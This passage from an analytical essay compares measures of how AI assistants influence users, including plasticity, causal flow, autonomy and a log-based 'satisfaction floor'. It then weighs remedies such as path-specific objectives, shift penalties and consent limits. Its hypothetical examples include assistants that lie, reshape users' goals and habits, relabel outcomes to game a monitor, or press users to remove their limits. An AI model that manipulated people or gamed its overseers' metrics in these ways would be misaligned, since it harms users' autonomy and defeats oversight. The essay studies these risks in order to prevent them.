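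Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the light goes on and off at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse has the most to react to and no control. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely. In the rooms between, the mouse has less to react to as its control increases.

People who take advice don't necessarily lose power over their lives, because the limit applies only to two flows between the same parties over the same periods. A person can listen in the morning and act in the afternoon, and a driver who has no influence on the assistant can still cross the river.

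Plasticity, which extends the one-step measure of steerability to a long exchange, seems like a natural way to measure how steerable someone has become. Abel and colleagues designed it to work over any period, so a researcher could compare a user's first month with their twelfth.

But learning from good advice also raises plasticity. Suppose a new user ignores the bridge reports, guesses, and crosses half the time. After a month they notice that the reports are accurate and begin to follow them. Their plasticity rises from zero to 1 bit a morning, and they now cross every day. If the assistant lied and the user came to trust it anyway, plasticity would rise by the same amount.

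A fall in plasticity toward the assistant is just as ambiguous, because it can mean that someone has learned the roads from the assistant and no longer needs to ask, or that they have stopped listening to anyone.

Plasticity can also miss influence completely. Abel and colleagues prove that it is zero for every agent in a deterministic environment, one that always responds to the same history in the same way. If an assistant gives every user the same advice not to settle down, no variation in what users do can depend on that advice, so their plasticity is zero even if they would all otherwise have bought a house. To detect this influence, a researcher would have to vary the advice, for example by giving it to a random half of users. If the advice alone decided whether people settled down, plasticity would then be 1 bit.

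Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that comes closer to behavior shaping. It measures how much observations affect the agent's policy rather than its individual actions. A driver who checks the report every morning and follows it has high plasticity in their actions but keeps the same policy. If the assistant persuaded them to stop checking other sources, their policy would change. This variant could therefore distinguish following advice from being changed by it. But a policy is much harder to observe than an action, and both education and manipulation can change a driver's policy.

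### An agent that plans to stay plastic

Until recently nobody had a method for maximizing plasticity. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, supply one for small problems whose rules the agent knows. A Bellman equation defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situations that follow. In theirs, the immediate reward for an action is

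log [ P(action | what the agent just observed and its previous step) / P(action | its previous step) ]

The measure is large when knowing what the agent just saw makes its action much easier to predict. Lucas and Precup prove that repeated calculation converges on a single solution, and that the agent does best by reacting to what it sees according to a fixed rule, with no need to randomize.

The method was tested in three small environments. In the first, which had two situations and two actions, the agent ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In the second, the agent steered along a five-lane road in random wind, and its least valuable action was to push against the edge of the road, where the wind had less room to move it. The third was a grid with two rooms, and the agent headed for the room where every move sent it to a random square instead of the one where it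 could choose where to go.

That choice follows from the definition, because an agent can only keep reacting if it keeps getting surprised. Lucas and Precup propose that machines that have to go on learning should balance plasticity against empowerment and ordinary reward. Their agent seeks its own plasticity, and the paper doesn't involve assistants or people. But their result suggests that if a designer tried to keep users open-minded by rewarding an assistant for their plasticity, the assistant would gain by surrounding them with unpredictable things to react to, such as an endlessly varied feed, whether or not they learned anything or could change any of it.

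### Causal flow

Other researchers have designed measures that address particular weaknesses of mutual information. In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) aim to separate influence from coincidence. An experimenter sets one variable from outside and measures how much of that change reaches other variables. Ay and Polani compare this to adding dye to a river to trace where the water goes.

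In one example, two devices each show 0 or 1, always differ, and both switch at every step. Each device might be copying the other's last state or reversing its own. Both mechanisms produce the same record, and transfer entropy, a common measure of directed influence, is zero for both. But if an experimenter sets the devices by hand, the information flow is 1 bit when they copy each other and zero when they don't.

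This test gives the right answer for the assistant that repeats the traffic news. The flow is zero because changing what the assistant says wouldn't change where the driver goes. But if the driver obeys the assistant, changing the report changes the driver's choice, so the flow is 1 bit whether the reports are usually true or usually false.

Ay and Polani also define a version that holds other variables fixed. If an experimenter fixes which bridge is open, an honest assistant can give only one report, and so can a consistent liar, so the measured flow to the driver is zero in both cases. An assistant that chooses its report by tossing a coin still transmits 1 bit. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) treats this kind of zero as a defect, since a cause shouldn't count as weak just because it copies something else. For judging assistants, this property is useful because the measure picks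 out influence that the facts don't account for.

The same paper raises a different problem, using an outcome that depends on whether two inputs match. Suppose the driver follows the assistant's report in a good mood and does the opposite in a bad one, and both moods are equally common. Whichever way the report is set, the driver is equally likely to take either bridge, so the measured flow is zero. Yet anyone who knew the driver's mood could use the report to send the driver to either bridge.

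Experiments can also disturb what they measure. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) questions how well measures based on intervention capture the information flow in an undisturbed system, and it proposes an alternative that needs no intervention. In practice, if an assistant gave random reports so that researchers could measure its influence, the driver would probably stop trusting it, and its influence would disappear.

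### Autonomy in bits

Bertschinger and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, tried to measure how far a system determines its own behavior. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, writes their measure as

autonomy = H(Vₜ | E) − H(Vₜ | Vₜ₋₁, E)

where Vₜ is the system's state now, Vₜ₋₁ is its previous state, and E is the recent history of its environment. The score is high when the environment leaves the system's behavior open but the system's own past settles it. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls these two requirements non-heteronomy and self-determination.

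If the driver's state is just their choice of bridge, an obedient driver scores zero, because the report determines the choice. A driver who tosses a coin also scores zero, because nothing determines it. This is an improvement on effective empowerment, which can reward random choices. A driver who ignores the assistant and alternates between the bridges scores 1 bit, although they get across only half the time. But one who always takes the north bridge scores zero, because their choice has no uncertainty for their own past to explain. So a person who has thought hard about a routine and stuck to it would score the same as someone who does whatever they are told.

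It is harder to choose how much of the environment's history to include in E. Suppose an assistant spent last year making someone restless, and they now look for new jobs unprompted. If E covers only the past week, their restlessness seems to come from within, and the measure counts it as autonomy. If E covers their whole life, anything they learned from parents, teachers or books counts against their autonomy. Albantakis asks whether memories of the environment should add to a system's autonomy or be discounted. The formula can't answer that question, which is much the same as asking whether an assistant's lasting influence on someone has become part of who they are.

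Bertschinger and colleagues call their proposal tentative. When a system and its environment influence each other, correlations don't reveal which is in control. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version that resolves this if researchers know how the parts interact. This version is still problematic when the system and its environment produce a result jointly, as the assistant and the driver's mood do.

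### Information that matters to the system

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, come closest to separating help from deceit. They ask which correlations between a system and its surroundings help the system keep existing, and calculate how much worse it would do if those correlations were scrambled. A bird that remembers where it hid food would be more likely to starve if someone moved it to a random forest, while a rock would do equally well in any field. In another example, an organism has 1,001 bits of information about its environment, but only the bit about where the food is affects its survival.

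The value of information can be negative on their account. They describe a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it, so it would do better knowing nothing. The same is true of the driver with the lying assistant, who would get across half the time by guessing.

Whether the measure detects this depends on how the researcher scores success. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use negative entropy, which is higher when the system's final state is more certain. Suppose all that counts about the driver is which side of the river they end up on. They are certain to end up across the river with an honest assistant and certain not to with a lying one. Both outcomes have zero entropy, so the lies score as high as the truth. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy and still be unlikely to be in a state it needs. They mention an alternative score, the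 probability of being in one of the right states, which gives the lies a negative value.

The table shows the measures for the obedient driver. The "value" rows compare the driver's results with what they would be if the reports had no connection to the bridges.

| Measure | Accurate reports | Reversed reports | Coin-toss reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed information from report to choice | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
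| Information the choice carries about the open bridge | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Causal flow from report to choice, with the open bridge fixed | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Autonomy of the driver | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Value of the information, scored by negative entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Value of the information, scored by the chance of crossing | +50 points | −50 points | 0 points |

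Only the bottom row separates accurate reports from reversed ones, and it does so because someone specified that the driver wants to cross. Kolchinsky and Wolpert based their theory on survival because they hoped to avoid assigning goals from outside. Survival is a reasonable standard for a bacterium, but nearly everything an assistant might talk a person into or out of is compatible with staying alive.

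### What interaction logs can show

If a measure has to refer to goals, designers need one they can calculate from the records of a working product. Capability-based power is difficult to estimate this way because it depends on how people would do if they pursued goals they may not have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a substitute, the satisfaction floor, which needs only two averages from the logs:

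- P is the share of interactions in which the person attains the goal they were pursuing.
- K is the average number of goals on the list that come true in an interaction, whether or not the person was pursuing them.

With N goals on the list, K/N is the rate at which a goal would come true by chance. The satisfaction floor measures, in bits, how far the actual success rate is from that chance rate:

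goal revelation ≥ P log₂ [P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)]

Suppose a travel assistant's users have eight possible goals and a typical trip satisfies two of them, so a goal would be met by chance 25% of the time. If users achieve their goal on 80% of trips, the floor is 0.96 bits. If an update cuts their success to 50%, the floor drops to 0.21 bits. At 25% it reaches zero, because pursuing a goal no longer makes it more likely to be met. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest that such a figure could help detect gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control to AI systems through many small, seemingly unremarkable steps.

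The floor isn't enough on its own, because it also rises when people do worse than chance. For the elevator that gets stuck one ride in ten, it is 0.65 bits when the wiring is right and 0.86 bits when someone has swapped the buttons, because never reaching the right destination is further from chance than reaching it 90% of the time. A monitor therefore also has to check that P is above K/N. Since P then provides most of the useful information, a designer might learn nearly as much from a chart of how often people get what they came for.

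To calculate the floor, designers need a list of goals and a way to divide the log into separate interactions, each with a single goal. They need to know which goals came true in each interaction, which software can often check if the goals are precise enough. The hardest thing to find out is which goal the person was pursuing. A user who types "get me to the airport" has stated the goal, but designers would have to ask a user who is browsing. The formula also assumes that every goal is equally common, so designers would have to reweight a log in which 97% of trips are to the office.

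Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the floor as a monitor and warn against using it as a reward, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. An assistant that supplied the labels itself could raise its score by labeling whatever happened as what the person had wanted.

Designers also can't use the floor to detect an assistant that changes users' goals. Suppose users pursue eight goals equally often, always attaining the four easy ones and attaining the four hard ones 60% of the time, and no interaction satisfies more than one goal. The floor is 1.97 bits. The assistant then talks everyone out of the hard goals. If the designers list only the goals that appear in the log, they now list four, users attain all of them, and the floor rises to 2 bits. The dashboard would show this as a small improvement, even though users had given up half of their original goals.

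Keeping the old list wouldn't solve this, because the log would contain no attempts at the abandoned goals, so designers couldn't estimate how often people would succeed at them. Very long goals may never enter the log, because the method judges each interaction over a fixed number of steps, and someone deciding whether to have a child may take years. Designers could separately track which goals people pursue and notice that the hard ones had disappeared, but they wouldn't know why, since people also drop goals because they have grown up, run out of money or changed their minds. To find out how much of the change the assistant caused, designers would need to know what similar people went on to want without it.

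## Removing the reward for changing the person

Designers can't tell from interaction logs how much an assistant has changed its users' goals, but they would have less need to know if the assistant had nothing to gain from changing them. For example, the commuter drives to the office on 97% of trips, and an assistant rewarded for effective empowerment would gain 1.76 bits a trip by getting them to use all four roads equally.

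### Scoring with a fixed model of the person

The simplest remedy is to calculate the score from a fixed model of the person that designers build before training. Each trip's score then depends on how the commuter used to choose, so an assistant that took them on a tour of the other three places would lose one morning's score and gain nothing later.

Empower, the coding assistant, works in a similar way. Ellis and colleagues used an untrained copy of the assistant to judge which code was predictable, and that copy stayed the same throughout.

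A fixed model doesn't remove every incentive, because it still has to predict what the person would do in situations the assistant could create. Suppose the assistant closes the office road. If the model predicts the commuter will divide their trips among the other roads in the old proportions, the score rises to 1.58 bits. If it predicts the commuter will drive to the barrier on 97% of trips and turn back, the score stays at 0.24 bits. Designers would have to check such predictions, particularly for situations absent from their data.

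The main drawback is that the assistant also gets no reward for teaching. A commuter who follows the office habit half the time, wherever they want to go, has 0.81 bits of capability-based power and would have 2 bits without the habit. If they asked for help breaking the habit and the assistant succeeded, its score would still be 0.81 bits because the model would still contain the habit.

The model also goes out of date. A car that relied on it might keep driving the commuter to the office after they had taken a job at the library. Designers could update the model, but if the assistant gets credit for scores under the next version, it again has a reason to change the habits that version will record. Updating may not free people from earlier influence either. In their work on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues point out that someone a system has kept in a particular state of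 mind may ask to stay there.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more general method. Designers mark some parts of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify what they should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them. A person's political beliefs might be one example. The system's score then leaves out any effect that runs through a delicate part:

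path-specific score of action a = expected score if the system does a, but Z develops as it would have under a default action

For the commuter, the delicate part, Z, is their habits, and the default is to leave them alone. The tour earns nothing on the first morning and 0.24 bits on each later trip, because the calculation assumes that the old habits continue. With a discount factor of 0.9, the tour earns 2.16 bits in total, compared with 2.4 for leaving the commuter alone. Under ordinary scoring, it would earn 18 bits.

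Farquhar and his co-authors show that freezing a model of someone's preferences is a special case, in which the preferences stay as they are by default. Designers can instead simulate how preferences would develop under a policy they trust, or use a rule for how preferences usually develop. They can also choose what to mark as delicate. If they mark the commuter's habits as delicate but not the commuter's ability to cycle, the assistant can still earn reward for cycling lessons.

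In a small example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short one earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them in. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person would still be in the way after a push. Farquhar and colleagues then made this agent act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. Similarly, the commuter's assistant would have no reason to break the office habit, but it would make use of the change if it broke the habit by mistake.

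The method removes the reward for influencing people but gives the system no reason to avoid influencing them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built, treating readers' interests as delicate. The recommenders were about as accurate as those trained in the ordinary way, and readers' interests changed more slowly. But interests still changed, because the simulated readers always became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations had some effect.

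Path-specific objectives are therefore safe only where accidental influence does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that this may be true of political beliefs, since people are influenced from many directions, but they know of no way to prove it. It seems less likely to be true of a commuter's habits. An assistant that announced the fastest road every morning could leave the commuter unable to find the way alone. If designers had marked navigation skills as delicate, the score would not include any later effects of that loss.

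Removing the reward for persuasion can also lead an assistant to obstruct people instead. In the earlier example of a couple deciding whether to have a child, the assistant's total was 10 if they went ahead, 28.1 if it made having a child impossible and 30 if it talked them out of it. If designers treat the couple's wants as delicate, the total for persuasion falls to 10, because the calculation assumes that the couple still go ahead. The total for obstruction stays at 28.1, so obstruction becomes the assistant's best option.

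The method is also difficult to apply. Designers need a diagram of what affects what and a way to observe mental states such as beliefs. Experiments alone generally can't identify these effects over more than one step, so designers also need a simulation or further assumptions.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) compared path-specific objectives with shielding, in which a monitor checks for unsafe strategies and substitutes a safe one. In two simple games, both methods stopped an agent from deceiving others, and the shielded agent tended to earn more reward. A shield for the commuter would replace the tour with ordinary directions, but only if the monitor detected the tour's purpose.

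### Penalizing shifts away from a baseline

Unlike a path-specific objective, a penalty on changes in the person can discourage side effects as well as deliberate influence. In their simulation of recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues added two terms to the reward:

reward = engagement judged by current tastes + engagement judged by original tastes + engagement judged by "natural" tastes

Users' natural tastes are those they would have developed with random recommendations. Adding the two terms lowered the long-term recommender's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The value of what users consumed rose from −0.08 to 6.21 when judged by their original tastes, and from −1.09 to 4.57 when judged by their natural tastes.

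A company couldn't look up its users' tastes as the researchers could, so Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on a model of users learned from 7,500 simulated click histories. The penalty worked almost as well with this model. But when they used the model to evaluate the recommender trained without a penalty, they estimated its combined score on the three measures at 7.17, when the true score was 3.36. A designer relying on the model would have correctly ranked the penalized recommender higher but underestimated how bad the unpenalized one was.

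The penalty also has to be large enough. Suppose the commuter's assistant is penalized 3 bits per trip times the drop in the share of trips that go to the office. Getting the commuter to use all four roads equally would lower that share from 97% to 25%, for a penalty of 2.16 bits and an entropy gain of only 1.76 bits. But the assistant would still benefit from a smaller change, and would do best by lowering the share to about 73%. The first few detours add the most entropy, so removing the incentive completely would require raising the 3 bits to about 6.6.

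Kanwal and Tran propose two firm limits instead of a penalty. One caps how far preferences may differ from the baseline at any time, and the other caps the sum of those differences over the whole period. If the commuter's office share could fall by at most ten percentage points, the assistant could raise its score to 0.76 bits, so it would have a reason to use the full allowance. The cap on the sum would restrict even small changes if they lasted. For example, a total of 5 would allow a ten-point shift for only 50 trips. Kanwal and Tran haven't tested either limit.

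Any penalty or limit of this kind needs a baseline, and each candidate has problems. If the baseline is the commuter's original habits, the assistant has a reason to resist changes that the commuter wants. Carroll and colleagues call their version of this baseline very crude, and they don't want a system that tries to keep preferences static.

Their ideal alternative is how people's preferences would develop if they could see everything available and choose freely. Random recommendations are a practical substitute, but they wouldn't be neutral for the commuter. Someone who followed random directions would use all four roads equally, so there would be no penalty for the change designers wanted to prevent. A better baseline might be what similar commuters do without the assistant, though designers would need to keep a group of commuters without it.

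### Penalizing false beliefs about other people

Heitzig and Potham proposed a narrower penalty in 2025, based on the divergence between what a person expects others to do and what the robot's model predicts they will do. In their 2026 paper, they add that the penalty would encourage the robot to share its model of human behavior with people.

Suppose the commuter's assistant says that half of their colleagues now take varied routes, when only 10% do. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, runs from zero when they match to 1 bit when they don't overlap. For this lie, it is about 0.15 bits. If the lie led the commuter to use all four roads equally, the assistant would gain 1.76 bits a trip, so designers would have to multiply the divergence by about twelve to cancel that gain.

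An advantage of this penalty is that it applies to what people believe, not to what the assistant says. It would still apply if the assistant told the commuter only true stories about colleagues who had changed their routes, and the commuter concluded that most colleagues had.

But the penalty doesn't cover truthful pressure. The assistant could remind the commuter every morning that 10% of their colleagues vary their routes, or mention that their manager is one of them. It could keep this up until the commuter gave in, and the penalty would stay at zero as long as the commuter's beliefs were accurate. The penalty also wouldn't cover lies about anything except people's behavior, such as a false report that the office road is closed.

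The assistant could also reduce the divergence by making a false belief come true. If it told every commuter in an office that half the others had changed their routes, enough of them might change to make the claim true. The penalty relies on the assistant's own model of how people behave. If that model is wrong, the assistant loses reward when people hold correct beliefs, which gives it a reason to mislead them.

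Neither paper tests the penalty. The 2025 paper's experiment was a small simulation in which a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of a person's way. Heitzig and Potham say their approach still needs to be assessed with real people.

### Disclosure, consent and limits that users set

Designers can also let people decide how much influence to accept. The commuter's assistant could label a suggestion as a way to vary their routes and say that it takes six minutes longer. The commuter could set a limit of one detour in every ten trips, ban detours before early meetings, and switch them off at any time. They could also allow cycling lessons but no other attempt to change their habits, a distinction that isn't possible with a fixed model.

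An assistant may have no incentive to disclose what it is doing. Heitzig and Potham's robot gains by making commitments that people can plan around, but they note that a robot maximizing channel capacity has no reason to make such commitments, since it doesn't model what people believe. Under effective empowerment, disclosure could even lower the score, because a commuter who knows why the assistant suggested a detour may not take it. Designers would therefore have to require the label regardless of its effect on the score.

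The assistant could also gain by getting the commuter to change the settings. One extra detour in ten trips would raise its score to at most 0.76 bits, so persuading the commuter to remove the limit could add another 1.24 bits a trip. The settings therefore belong on a screen that designers control, where the assistant can't alter them or choose when they appear. Designers could also treat the commuter's choice of limit as delicate, so that the assistant gets no reward for influencing it.

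Asking for consent every time also has drawbacks. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis of a robot that asks people to confirm orders, the best number of requests can first rise and then fall as people make more mistakes, because people may also fail to confirm an order they meant to give. The analysis covers random slips, but not a commuter who is tired of the question and agrees without reading it. More requests would probably make that problem worse.

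### Trials with people

Empower is the only one of these systems that researchers have tested with real users, and that study didn't measure changes in habits. The evidence for path-specific objectives and shift penalties comes from simulations.

The closest thing to a trial of consent is the six-week study of music listeners who chose a genre to explore. Every participant chose one, so the study can't show whether choosing made any difference. The 2026 tests of language models instructed to support users' autonomy used simulated users.

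Researchers could test these remedies directly by randomly assigning commuters to an assistant with or without one of them, then switching the assistant off and recording which roads the commuters take. The podcast experiment on Spotify included a similar follow-up.
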